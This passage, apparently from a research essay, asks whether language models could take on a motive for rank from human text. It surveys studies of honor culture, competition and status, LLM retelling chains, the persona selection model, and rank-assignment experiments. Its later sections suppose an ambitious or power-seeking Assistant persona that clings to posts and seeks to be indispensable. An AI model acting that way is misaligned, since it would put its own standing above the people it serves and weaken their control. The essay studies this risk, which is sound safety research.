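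The researchers took saliva samples from another 173 students before and after the walk to measure cortisol, which rises with stress, and testosterone, which rises around contests for dominance. A further 148 students met a second actor, 1.91 metres tall and weighing 114 kilograms, who strode towards them down a corridor where tables left room for only one person to pass. The researchers recorded how close each student came to him before giving way. Each student then shook hands with another man, who rated how domineering the student seemed.

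| Average for each group | Southern, insulted | Southern, control | Northern, insulted | Northern, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Distance at giving way | 0.9 m | 2.7 m | 1.5 m | 1.9 m |
| Domineering manner (higher = more) | 3.90 | 2.95 | 3.61 | 3.35 |

Cohen and colleagues tested these results with a contrast that multiplies the average for insulted southerners by 3 and subtracts the averages of the other three groups. For cortisol that gives 3 × 79 − 42 − 33 − 39 = 123, where zero would mean that insulted southerners were no different from the rest. The contrast was significant for all four measures in the table. It is less decisive for the hormones, because a positive result can come partly from southerners reacting more to everything, or from an insult affecting everybody a little. The cortisol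 readings also varied widely, with a standard deviation among insulted southerners of 158 percentage points, twice their average rise.

The evidence on behaviour is better and helps to separate *w* from *R*. Southerners in the control group gave way earliest of all and seemed the least domineering, which suggests that a southern upbringing had not made them care more about rank in general (*w*). If it had, they should have been pushier than northerners all the time. Insulted southerners were no more inclined than anyone else to see anger in photographs of faces, to expect a fight in ambiguous situations, or to exaggerate their push-ups and drinking on a questionnaire. They did believe that a man who had witnessed the insult thought them less manly, though their opinion of themselves did not change. Their culture seems to have taught them how much standing a man loses when he is insulted and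 how to win it back, which is part of a standard of rank (*R*).

Students reacted about as strongly when nobody had seen the insult, which fits this account badly because an unseen insult can't damage a reputation. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to their design, in which the witnesses were strangers whom the student would never meet again. Another explanation is that southerners may have internalised the norm and would have felt bound to answer an insult even with nobody else around. In that case they had learned a motive, though a narrow one.

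The main weakness is that researchers can't randomly assign children to grow up in Georgia or Ohio. Southerners were also a minority at Michigan, which may have made them quicker to take offence, and Cohen and colleagues wanted someone to repeat the work at a southern university, where northerners would be the minority. They defined a southerner as someone who had lived in the South for at least six years. To find enough participants, they counted Nevada as part of the South in the later experiments and added Kansas and Colorado in the last one.

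Few southerners herd animals for a living now, so something else must keep the norm going. In *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen sent employers across the United States letters from fictitious job applicants who said they had killed someone in a conflict over honor. Companies in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North. If employers forgive such a killing, a man risks less by following the norm.

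The economist Pauline Grosjean traced the pattern over two centuries in *A History of Violence* (2014). She found that Southern counties with more Scots-Irish settlers in the late eighteenth century have more homicides today, especially where early legal institutions were weak. She found no such link outside the South. This is evidence against a genetic explanation, because settlers would have carried their genes wherever they went.

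### Willingness to compete among the Maasai and the Khasi

In Western experiments, men choose to compete more often than women do. In *Gender Differences in Competition*, Gneezy, Leonard and List (2009) asked whether this also holds among the Maasai of Tanzania, who are strongly patriarchal, and the Khasi of north-east India, who are matrilineal (family membership and inheritance pass through women).

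Each participant had ten chances to throw a tennis ball into a bucket three metres away. Before throwing, they chose between two payment schemes. The first paid a fixed sum per successful throw, 500 shillings in Tanzania or 20 rupees in India. The second paid three times as much per success, but only if the participant beat an unseen opponent. Ignoring ties, someone with probability *p* of winning earns 3*p* times as much on average by competing, so competing pays more when *p* is above one third. Two evenly matched players would each earn 50% more on average by competing.

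Among the Maasai, 50% of the 40 men and 26% of the 34 women chose to compete. Among the Khasi, 39% of the 28 men and 54% of the 52 women did. With samples this small, the 15-point gap between Khasi women and men has a standard error of about 12 points, so on its own it could easily be chance. The gap between men and women differs by 39 points between the two societies, with a standard error of about 16, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that men's greater tendency to compete is not universal, but weak evidence that it reverses.

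A later study by some of the same researchers supports that reading. Andersen, Ertac, Gneezy, List and Maximiano (2013), in *Gender, Competitiveness, and Socialization at a Young Age*, compared children in a matrilineal and a patriarchal society. They found no gap in competitiveness between boys and girls at any age in the matrilineal society, but in the patriarchal one girls became less competitive around puberty. Since girls go through puberty in both societies, the timing suggests that the gap came from what adults start to expect of girls at that age.

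Gneezy and colleagues come closer to measuring a motive than the honor experiments do, because players could not see their opponents and so had little prospect of gaining their respect. But a woman who wants to beat others might still decline to compete because she doubts her aim or dislikes risking her pay. The result shows that upbringing can change a disposition to compete, but not whether people who avoid competing for money would compete just as hard for something their society lets them win.

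### Foragers who suppress would-be dominators

Chimpanzees and most settled farming societies have steep hierarchies, but most nomadic foragers do not. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that foragers still have the motives that produce hierarchies and that their groups suppress those motives by force. He calls this a "reverse dominance hierarchy". According to a review of his book *Hierarchy in the Forest* in American Scientist, subordinates in such a society watch for anyone trying to dominate and act together to keep them in check, aggressively if necessary.

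People who would all like to rule can still prefer a norm that stops anyone from ruling. Suppose that ruling a band of *n* adults benefits the ruler by *b* and harms each of the others by *c*. If everyone has an equal chance of becoming the ruler, each person can expect *b*/*n* − *c*(*n* − 1)/*n* from having a ruler, and zero from equality. Having a ruler is then better only if *b* is more than (*n* − 1) times *c*. In a band of 25, the benefit of ruling would have to be more than 24 times the harm of being ruled. The foragers can therefore hate being bossed about and enjoy bossing others, as many people do, and still mock, desert or kill anyone who tries to rule.

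In the 1960s, the anthropologist Richard Lee bought his !Kung hosts in the Kalahari an enormous ox for Christmas, and for days they told him it was a bag of bones. One of them later explained that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief, so they belittle his meat to humble him. This practice lowers *R* for a big kill, or at least for showing off about it. It would be pointless if hunters had no tendency to become arrogant after success.

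Boehm's evidence comes from ethnographers' reports, not experiments. Visitors are more likely to hear about a memorable execution than about the years without one, and most of the foragers anthropologists have met already lived near farmers or states. No ethnographer watched a hierarchical group become egalitarian. But Boehm's main claim doesn't depend on precise counts. If the motive to dominate had disappeared, groups would not need to stay watchful, and the descendants of foragers might not have built kingdoms so readily after settling. Forager equality is the clearest case here of culture greatly changing behaviour without changing *w*.

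### Achievement in children's readers

In all these cases, people or animals learned from companions they could see. The psychologist David McClelland looked for the effects of a motive carried by text. In *The Achieving Society* (1961), he asked whether countries whose schoolbooks were full of striving later grew richer faster.

He studied a motive he called the "need for achievement", meaning the desire to do something better, faster and with less effort. It is not a desire for rank. He later wished he had called it a need for efficiency, because critics kept mistaking it for a wish to succeed. He also scored the same stories for a need for power, which includes wanting other people's admiration and is closer to status-seeking, but his best-known result concerns achievement.

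McClelland wanted stories written for children of about eight to ten, who were old enough for a plot but too young for politics. He collected 21 stories from each of 23 countries for the years around 1925 and from each of 40 countries for the years around 1950. His assistants chose the stories at random from widely used school reading books. Translators put them into plain English, and the characters were given stock names such as Peter and Mary so that the scorers could not guess the country. The scorers read more than 1,300 stories in mixed order. A story about achievement earned 2 points, plus 1 for each of several further signs, such as hope of success or fear of failure.

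Two scorers agreed closely, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.98. The countries also differed consistently. When McClelland split each country's stories into two random halves, the halves' scores correlated at 0.67 for the earlier readers and 0.59 for the later ones.

McClelland measured growth by electricity production, comparing each country's increase with the increase predicted from its starting level. Achievement scores for the stories in the 1950 readers correlated at 0.43 with growth from 1954 to 1958. His colleague David Winter later extended the period to 1950–1967 and found a correlation of 0.39. Squaring these correlations shows that the stories could account for 18% and 15% of the differences in growth. McClelland also reported the same link between readers from the 1920s and growth after 1929, in a different set of countries.

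McClelland's own data cast doubt on the idea that the stories reflected, or had created, a motive in the people who read them. He also scored stories written by students in several countries. Across seven samples, there was almost no correlation (−0.10) between the students' scores and those of their country's readers. The Lebanese and Indian books had identical scores, yet 39% of the Indian students' stories were about achievement, compared with 22% of the Lebanese students'. Japanese students scored high although their country's books scored low. Most of the samples were small and privileged, so they may represent their countries badly. But McClelland concluded that the books might express something more like "national aspirations" than the private motives of any group. He could see even from a quick look that the Russian stories of the 1920s were meant to teach peasants' children traits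 their parents did not have.

A third factor might also explain both the stories and the growth. McClelland called the lack of any test for such a factor one of the biggest weaknesses in the book. The political scientist Kenneth Southwood later supplied data on 22 characteristics of the countries in the 1950 sample, from literacy to political unrest. Achievement scores still predicted growth after controlling for the characteristics that mattered, but the result was only just significant (*t* = 2.13). With about 40 countries and so many characteristics to choose from, a result that close to the threshold could easily disappear with a different selection.

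Beugelsdijk and Smeets (2008), in *Entrepreneurial Culture and Economic Growth*, re-estimated the effect of children's stories on economic growth using better statistical models, which had become standard since McClelland's time, and found no support for his thesis. Their result leaves little reason to believe that the stories made countries richer. It has less bearing on whether the stories changed the children, which neither they nor McClelland tested directly.

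McClelland applied the same scoring to folk tales from 45 small-scale societies. Of the societies that scored high, 74% had some full-time entrepreneurs, such as traders or independent craftsmen, compared with 35% of those that scored low. The Ashanti of West Africa were an exception, with many entrepreneurs and a very low score. In one of their tales, the spider Ananse holds a butting contest with an elephant, sends other animals to take the blows for him, and then kills the elephant with a steel wedge. The scorers gave him no points for achievement because the tale never mentions that he wants to win. Anyone who searches text for a motive faces the same problem, since a story can show ambition without naming it.

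McClelland later tried to change a motive more directly. After the book came out, he and his colleagues ran short, intensive courses for businessmen in many countries and found that their need for achievement rose, "or some reasonable facsimile thereof". The courses taught people to think and write in terms that score highly on the test, so higher scores could show a new motive or merely a new way of writing stories. By 1976 McClelland saw a country's popular literature as an ideological climate that shapes what people consider important and what their society rewards, which is mostly *R* in the terms used here.

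The children's readers that McClelland studied remain the closest human precedent for the idea that text can pass on a motive. They do not establish it, because he could not give different books to two similar groups of children. Researchers can run that experiment on language models by training similar models on different text.

### Evidence for an inherited base

Children who learn to care about rank may start with unequal inborn tendencies to do so. Twin studies estimate how much of the difference between people goes with their genes. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up equally alike in other ways, doubling the gap between their correlations gives the heritability:

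*h*² = 2(*r*_identical − *r*_fraternal)

If a measure correlated at 0.30 between identical twins and 0.15 between fraternal twins, its heritability would be 0.30, meaning that 30% of the variation between people would be associated with genetic differences.

In a study of male twins from Minnesota, Arvey, Rotundo and colleagues (2006) attributed part of the variation in holding leadership positions to genes, and the rest to experiences the twins had not shared and measurement error. Tellegen and colleagues (1988) compared twins raised together with twins raised apart and found a higher heritability, 0.54, for social potency, a personality trait that includes enjoying leadership and influence over others. This trait is closer to *w* than a job title is, because a person can rise to a senior post through talent or luck without wanting it much.

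These estimates count against the view that people learn all their ambition, but they do not show that culture has little effect on it. Heritability describes differences within one population at one time and does not explain the population's average level. Height is highly heritable, yet average height has risen by several centimetres in many countries within a few generations because people ate better. A society could likewise double everyone's ambition without changing how heritable ambition is. Genes might also affect ambition through traits other than motivation. Tall, confident or clever people may come to enjoy leading because others follow them.

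Studies of infants can examine responses to rank before culture has had much time to shape them. The babies in the studies that Zeng and colleagues reviewed could already predict who would yield. Thomas, Thomsen and colleagues (2018) found that children of 21 to 31 months preferred a puppet that won the right of way because another puppet gave in, but not one that won by force. So by around the age of two, before anyone has taught them much about status, children already favour those whom others defer to. This preference doesn't show that they want to win themselves, and by that age they have already watched parents and siblings settle many disputes.

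Different societies also show regularities in what they reward. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation*, asked 2,751 people in 14 countries how each of 240 personal characteristics would affect someone's status. A separate group of 515 Americans rated how strongly each characteristic suggested that a person was able and willing to benefit others, or able and willing to harm them. Higher ratings of either kind went with higher status when the researchers analysed them separately. When they analysed the two together, the benefit ratings still predicted status, but the harm ratings added nothing to the prediction.

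This limits how freely *R* can vary. Cultures seem to agree that someone who is useful to others deserves more respect than someone who is merely dangerous, though they may disagree about whether a hunter or a software engineer deserves more. Evolved psychology could produce this agreement, but other explanations are possible. Every group gains by rewarding useful members, and people in 14 modern countries have watched many of the same films. The survey did not measure how much anyone wanted status.

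### The limit common to all the cases

Every learner in these cases already had an evolved motivational system. The young baboons arrived in the Forest Troop ready to compete and with nervous systems that grooming could calm. The southern students had learned what counts as an insult, but an insult could raise their cortisol only because their bodies already had a stress response. Khasi girls, Kalahari hunters and children reading schoolbooks had enjoyed praise and disliked humiliation before their culture taught them what to be proud of.

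The cases can therefore show that culture directs, restrains or perhaps strengthens a desire, but not that it creates one, because no human or baboon has ever started with *w* at zero. Zador and LeCun could accept every finding here and still hold that the learning acted on an existing desire that machines lack.

The cases also do not show that an inherited desire is necessary, because if every learner has one, there are no learners without it for comparison. A language model starts training without stress hormones or any pleasure in being groomed or praised, and everything it learns about rank comes from the writing of people who had such feelings.

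## How predicting ambitious people could make a model ambitious

Details about rank can reach a model through human text only if somebody remembered them and thought them worth repeating. Experiments on retelling suggest that people pass on details about high-ranking people more reliably than details about those in the middle, so champions and bullies may be more common in writing than in ordinary life.

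### What people pass on about rank

In a transmission chain, one person reads a text and writes down what they remember, the next person does the same with that version, and so on. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2020), in *The Cultural Transmission of Prestige and Dominance Social Rank Cues*, ran 30 chains of four people each, using descriptions of three invented footballers. John scores the most goals in the league, and his teammates admire him, copy him and vote unanimously to make him captain. Bill has injured two teammates in training and appointed himself captain, and people invite him to parties because they don't want to make him angry. James is an average player who wanted to be captain and got two votes.

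The researchers scored each retelling for 14 details about each man. On average, people recalled 5.12 details about John, 5.15 about Bill and 3.79 about James. They recalled about 35% more about the high-ranking men than about the middle-ranking one, whether high rank rested on admiration or on fear. Jiménez and Mesoudi had expected people to recall the dominant man best, because overlooking a bully can do more harm than overlooking an expert, but they found no difference between the two high-ranking men. The advantage of high rank appeared in the first retelling and did not grow in later ones, so stories do not seem to become increasingly about rank as they spread.

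The result may have little to do with rank itself. People remember stories well when they evoke strong emotions such as admiration and fear, and "top scorer" is more concrete than "average player". These alternative explanations matter to psychologists, but they hardly matter for a language model, which learns from what people wrote regardless of why they wrote it. The lack of footballers at the bottom of the hierarchy is a more serious gap, because people may remember outcasts just as well as captains.

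In an earlier experiment, the same researchers attributed arguments about tablets in schools to the head of a university education department, an airline pilot or a cleaner. Prestige bias predicts that people would pass on the department head's arguments best, but they passed on all three sets equally well. High rank helped a story spread when the story was about a high-ranking person, but not when it came from one.

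### What models pass on

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) tried the same method on a language model in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. They asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, now long out of date, to shorten material from five experiments on people, then to shorten its own summary, and then to shorten that second summary. In all five cases, ChatGPT kept more of the content that people also tend to keep. The last column of the table gives the estimated difference in the share of details that survived, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

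| Material | What ChatGPT kept more of | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A couple's dinner party for the husband's boss | Details that fit gender stereotypes | 0.058 |
| A girl's flight to Australia | Bad events over good ones | 0.117 |
| A student's day | An affair with a professor over the weather | 0.321 |
| A report on a product | Possible injuries over other facts | 0.523 |
| Two invented creation myths | Negative, social and biologically strange details | 0.076 |

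Psychologists often explain these preferences by evolution, since ancestors who ignored threats or gossip would have done worse. ChatGPT did not evolve this way, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield argue that it acquired the preferences from its training text, which people had already filtered through generations of retelling. If they are right, a model can acquire a tendency from text alone, even if that tendency evolved in people. But a tendency to mention some things more than others is very different from wanting something. None of the five experiments tested for a preference for information about rank, although the dinner-party story mentions the husband's hope for a promotion.

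ChatGPT also differed from people in two ways. People had kept gossip and ordinary social information equally well, whereas ChatGPT favoured gossip. At the start of a chain, people had remembered details that break gender stereotypes better than details that fit them, but ChatGPT favoured the stereotypical details from the first step. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that a person's attention, memory and wish to communicate can each favour different content, while a model's bias can come only from its training. A review of the method, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, infers that if a model trained on internet text has these biases, they probably shape human culture outside the laboratory too.

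Longer chains give a milder picture. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models, which had to rephrase a text, continue it or take inspiration from it. They looked for attractors, meaning points towards which texts drift wherever they start. To find them, they fitted a straight line relating a property of the last text, *y*, to the same property of the first, *x*:

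*y* = *I* + *sx*

If each new chain starts where the last one ended and *s* is between −1 and 1, the property approaches *I*/(1 − *s*). The pull towards that point has strength 1 − *s*. Suppose rudeness is scored from 0 to 1, with *I* = 0.02 and *s* = 0.1. A text that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.11 after one chain and about 0.03 after two, then settles near 0.02.

Toxicity, which includes rude and disrespectful language, did settle close to zero, and its attractors were stronger than those for the other properties. The pull was stronger when models had more freedom over what to write. Insults are a common way to assert dominance, so these results count against the idea that a model left to itself will drift towards sounding like Bill. Post-training doesn't fully explain the low toxicity, because the attractor was in about the same place in the two cases where Perez and colleagues compared a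 base model with its post-trained version. This may be because developers had already removed abusive text from the training data.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found a similar pull in chains of 100 steps with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to wildly overconfident. The versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness and all ended near 4.4. Strong emotion also faded, though the type of emotion often stayed the same. Of the chains that began with an angry post about being forced out of a job, 94% ended in anger, while only 4% of those that began with disgust ended in disgust. When the researchers asked the model to pass the message to a human reader, the share of angry texts fell to 59%, so the audience evidently affects how much resentment a model expresses.

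These findings are compatible with those of 2023, because Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which original details survived, whereas the later studies measured the tone of the whole text. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* suggests that a reteller may keep negative details and still hold the overall emotion steady by adding new material. A calm summary can therefore still tell the story of a feud. A model relaying a message also has no title, credit or control to compete for, so the chains show how models talk by default but give little evidence of what they would do with a chance to gain status or power.

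### What writing over-represents and what it omits

Even without measuring it, we can predict some of the ways the written record exaggerates ambition. Biographers write about generals more often than about their clerks. Novels need conflict, which is harder to build around a contented person in a modest job. People list their promotions on professional websites and rarely mention the ones they declined. People who write for the public have chosen to seek an audience, so they may care more about recognition than people who don't. A model trained on this text could easily overestimate how much people care about getting ahead.

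Writing also omits much of the bodily side of rank. The footballers' teammates keep their eyes fixed on John and avoid looking at Bill, and a model can learn how such glances go with respect and fear, but not what it is like to meet Bill's eye. The insulted southerners' cortisol rose in the corridor experiments, but nothing they wrote that day would have shown it. If a motive for rank depends on such bodily rewards and pains, a model can't get it from text, though their absence matters less if a lasting tendency is enough to count as a motive.

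Physical limits also restrain ambition. People competing for status get tired, fall ill or go home for dinner, but writers usually leave these moments out because they are uneventful. A character built from text might therefore copy the campaign for promotion without the fatigue that makes most people stop.

### From a character's aims to the Assistant's

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest account of how prediction could turn into a disposition. It illustrates the first step with a story about an office rivalry that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, not knowing that he has been pursuing the same job for months. David has to choose between helping a friend and protecting his ambitions, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, a model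 needs some representation of what David wants, what Linda believes and why a lukewarm reference would serve him.

This is knowledge about rank, the first of the four levels. The next step in the argument is that the model uses the same internal resources for the Assistant as for David. Researchers can split a model's internal activity into patterns called features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features found in a base model usually keep their meaning after post-training. Some respond to sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm in human-written text, and artificially activating one of these makes the Assistant show the same trait. Marks and colleagues also cite work on a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

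*Whether, Not Which* (2026), a separate study, found that simple classifiers could detect emotional content from the internal activity of base models as accurately as from that of post-trained models. The information was already present before post-training, which only rearranged it. A model therefore has a representation of envy from reading about envious people before it is trained as an assistant. Marks and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence may make their theory look stronger than it is, because researchers may find features that come from human text easier to recognise than new ones.

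When post-training selects and refines one character, that character can have traits that nobody asked for. Claude has written about "our ancestors" craving sugar, as if it were human. While running a vending-machine business, a Claude model told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did.

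The panic is the most useful of these examples, because training a model to play well wouldn't teach it to panic. The most likely source is the many people in its training text who panicked when they were losing. If one unhelpful human trait can survive post-training, an interest in rank might too. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar "personality traits like ambition, megalomania, paranoia, or resentment". They infer this from their theory, and none of the examples above shows a model seeking rank.

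In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggests that a model could acquire power-seeking as a persona, from fiction or from pre-training in general. He notes that some people enjoy the idea of being "evil masterminds" more than whatever the masterminds are trying to accomplish. He thinks the usual argument for instrumental power-seeking wrongly assumes that a model pursues a single goal with relentless logic.

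Amodei's mastermind puts a high weight, *w*, on rank itself, unlike the coffee robot in Russell's example. Amodei presents this scenario as one of many things that could go wrong and denies that it is inevitable. He runs the company where Marks, Lindsey and Olah work, so his essay and their theory should not count as two independent opinions.

### How three answers could change the odds

Marks and colleagues describe a simple version of selection in which each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose a base model allows for only two kinds of Assistant, equally able and helpful, but only one of them ambitious. The odds of the ambitious one start at 1 to 9, a probability of 0.1. Developers then reward three answers. In the first, the Assistant takes charge of a stalled project. In the second, it defends its own plan against criticism, and in the third, it insists on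 redoing work that was already good enough. Developers might like all three for reasons unrelated to rank.

Suppose also that each answer is three times likelier to come from the ambitious character. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by 3 for each answer:

1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/9 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 0.75. The probability of the ambitious character has therefore risen from 0.10 to 0.25, then 0.50, then 0.75, although nobody rewarded ambition. If that character would cling to a coordinator's post 80% of the time and the other character would do so 5% of the time, the chance of this behaviour has risen from about 13% to 61%.

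The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the three answers as independent evidence. If they were near copies of each other, the second and third would add little. When a user has told the Assistant to take charge, doing so shows obedience rather than ambition, and the multiplier falls to about 1. If the Assistant then gave a colleague the credit in three answers, and the unambitious character was three times as likely as the ambitious one to give each answer, the probability would return to 0.1. Assistants spend most of their training serving other people's aims, which should favour the unambitious character.

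Real post-training uses far more than three examples, so even slight differences in how likely each character is to give an answer can matter. A thousand independent answers that the ambitious character is only 1% more likely to give would multiply its odds by about 21,000. If it were 1% less likely to give each one, its odds would fall nearly to zero. But even a million algebra questions would leave the odds at 1 to 9, because both characters would answer them the same way. On this view, what a model inherits from human text matters most in situations that post-training rarely covers. An agent that rarely faced losing a title in post-training would do what people in its training text usually do when they are about to lose one.

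### Where the persona account may be incomplete

Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that training only reweights existing characters, and they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. One extreme view is that the underlying model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them, which people illustrate with a shoggoth, a tentacled monster wearing a friendly mask. The opposite view is that the model resembles an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own.

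Between these extremes, post-training might create a simple mechanism that chooses which character to run. Marks and colleagues imagine one that switches characters until the user becomes engaged, even though none of the characters cares about engagement. A similar mechanism could switch characters until the user offers praise. The system would then behave as if it sought status, but a search would find no ambitious character inside it.

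One of their tests shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect how the model predicts other characters' words. In the test, a user tosses a coin to decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 will solve a probability puzzle, which it likes, or plan the poisoning of a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. The model had to predict the rest of the user's message, and it predicted "heads", the result that leads to the puzzle, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two results about equal chances, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own answers. The whole model may have acquired the preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters the model writes.

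Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had two models choose between thousands of pairs of tasks and found a direction in each model's internal activity that predicted its choices. In one model, Gemma-3-27B, they could move the chance of choosing a given task from about 1% to 99% by strengthening this direction for one task and weakening it for the other.

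Gilg and colleagues found the direction using the ordinary Assistant, but it also helped predict what other personas would choose. An evil persona's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15), yet predictions based on the Assistant's direction correlated at 0.24 with the evil persona's choices. Different personas therefore seem to share part of the machinery for valuing things. An ambitious persona would only need to use that existing machinery to value something different. The study found no clear sign of a single set of preferences behind all the personas, which is some evidence against the shoggoth idea. Its tasks were ordinary requests such as coding, mathematics and fiction, along with some harmful ones, so it remains unclear whether models represent rank as something good.

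### Learning a culture without wanting to

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points to a difference between people and models that could undermine the whole argument. People absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, whereas a model absorbs it only because it is trained to predict text. A child cares about rank (*w*) first, and therefore has a reason to learn what the group rewards (*R*). A model could learn every society's *R* and still have no *w*, as Zador and LeCun would expect.

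The difference is real, but text records both what people admire and what they did to get it. The story of Linda and David would make little sense if David knew that vice-presidents are important but did not care, so a model that predicts David well has to represent someone with a positive *w*. Byrnes's point shows that a model can learn without any drive to learn, but the characters it learns to simulate may still have drives, and post-training may pick one that does.

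A finding about reasoning supports this reply. People solve the same logical problem better when its content is familiar or believable, and some psychologists have explained one famous example by evolved mechanisms for reasoning about social rules. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that models pick up such effects by imitating enough human language, without anyone building human mechanisms into them. A habit of reasoning is not a motive, but the finding shows that an evolved cause in people does not rule out a learned cause in models.

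Social transmission can also take place without a drive. *Machine culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, defines social learning as learning influenced by observing other individuals "or their products". Books and forum posts are such products, so pre-training fits the definition whatever the learner feels. A drive also filters what a learner copies. A boy who despises the local bully may refuse to copy him, but training a model on the bully's messages adjusts its parameters to predict them.

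Byrnes's objection is stronger for new situations. People who care about status will soon care about a new way to earn it, as contributors to an online encyclopaedia do. A character that a model learned from text might pursue the corner offices and knighthoods that people write about, but not a form of rank that exists only among machines, such as first claim on shared computing time. If so, the model has copied ambitious human behaviour but not a general motive for rank.

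Byrnes thinks that today's language models are mostly well behaved, in large part because they imitate people. He worries more about the future, when he expects training by reward to matter more and competition to favour more aggressive and determined agents. Marks and colleagues also think that much more post-training could make models less like human characters, although they noticed no such change in 2025, when post-training grew substantially. If Byrnes is right, learning from human text may improve models' behaviour more than it harms it.

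### Modest heroes and condemned tyrants

Plenty of human writing favours restraint. Usurpers come to bad ends in tragedies, preachers warn against pride, and boastful characters in children's stories get humbled. People in the footballer chains added their own judgement that Bill was mean, nasty and a bully, and they called John kind and friendly. A model that learns to predict such writing learns that admirable people seldom grab power. Post-training it to act like someone helpful and honest should therefore be unlikely to make it act like a tyrant.

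Ambitious characters who resemble the Assistant may be a less obvious but greater worry than tyrants. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that after training on stories about people, the Assistant picked up habits more often from characters who resembled it. Helpful characters influenced it more than dismissive ones, and characters from elite universities influenced it more than otherwise identical characters from less famous ones. The researchers note that such influence from purely human characters may conflict with the persona selection model. If the same holds for ambition, stories about Nero may influence the Assistant less than stories about a brilliant, courteous adviser who badly wants to be indispensable. Such advisers are common in fiction and biography, and writers often approve of them.

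Modest language is also poor evidence of modest aims. John, the most admired of the footballers, is modest about his skill, and so is James, whom hardly anyone wanted as captain. An assistant that thanks its colleagues and plays down its own part could resemble either man, and we could not tell from its tone whether it would give up a leading role to a more capable colleague.

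## Experiments that assign models a high or low rank

Testing how a model behaves once it has a rank is easier than testing whether it is motivated to seek one. An experimenter can tell one copy of a model that it is in charge and another that it is a trainee, then record which copy defers to the other.

### A senior and a junior copy of one model

In 1972 the sociologists Joseph Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch published an experiment on enlisted members of the US Air Force. Pairs of participants judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white, which was close to guesswork. Each person believed that one of the pair was an officer, saw the partner's choice and could then change their own. Participants deferred more often to a supposed officer, although rank has no bearing on the ability to judge rectangles.

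In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, Barkett (2026) adapted this design for language models. Each trial had four steps.

1. Two separate instances of a model rated the same film review from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive).
2. Each instance read a description of its partner's background.
3. Each saw both ratings.
4. Each gave a final rating, after reading that it was legitimate and valuable to take a partner's judgement into account.

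The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, described one instance as a "senior expert and team leader" and the other as a "junior trainee". Barkett counted an instance as deferring if its final rating was more than 0.01 closer to its partner's first rating. Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. Other pairs were GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model.

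| Pair | Ranks, in the same order | First deferred | Second deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano and its copy | Senior, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and its copy | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | None given | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

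Between identical models, the junior deferred 35 percentage points more often than the senior. Compared with copies of equal rank, the junior deferred 15 points more often and the senior 18 points less often, so slightly more of the gap came from the senior deferring less than from the junior deferring more.

Even that split is uncertain, because an instance can defer only when the two first ratings differ, and copies with the same instructions will often give the same rating. Copies with different instructions probably disagree more often, which would make the junior look more deferential than it was. This doesn't affect the 35-point gap, because both members of a pair face the same disagreements.

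The reported numbers of trials also conflict. The methods chapter gives 50 per condition, but the results list between 497 and 499, and the confidence intervals fit the larger number. With only 50 trials per condition, the 35-point gap would still be nearly four standard errors from zero, but the junior's 15-point rise would be only about one and a half standard errors from zero and could easily be chance.

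### Rank as information and as an instruction

Barkett's ranks were relevant to the task, unlike the officer's rank in 1972. An agent with no interest in status should still listen to someone who is better at rating reviews. Suppose the junior's ratings typically miss the truth by 0.2 and the senior's by 0.1, with independent errors. The best estimate weights each rating by the inverse of its squared error, so the senior's counts four times as much. If the junior says 0.5 and the senior says 0.7, both should settle on

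(1 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.7) / 5 = 0.66

The junior's rating moves by 0.16 and the senior's by only 0.04. Trusting the description of who is the expert is enough to produce both shifts, without any feeling about rank. Barkett's measure records only whether a rating moved, not how far, so it would count both as deferring.

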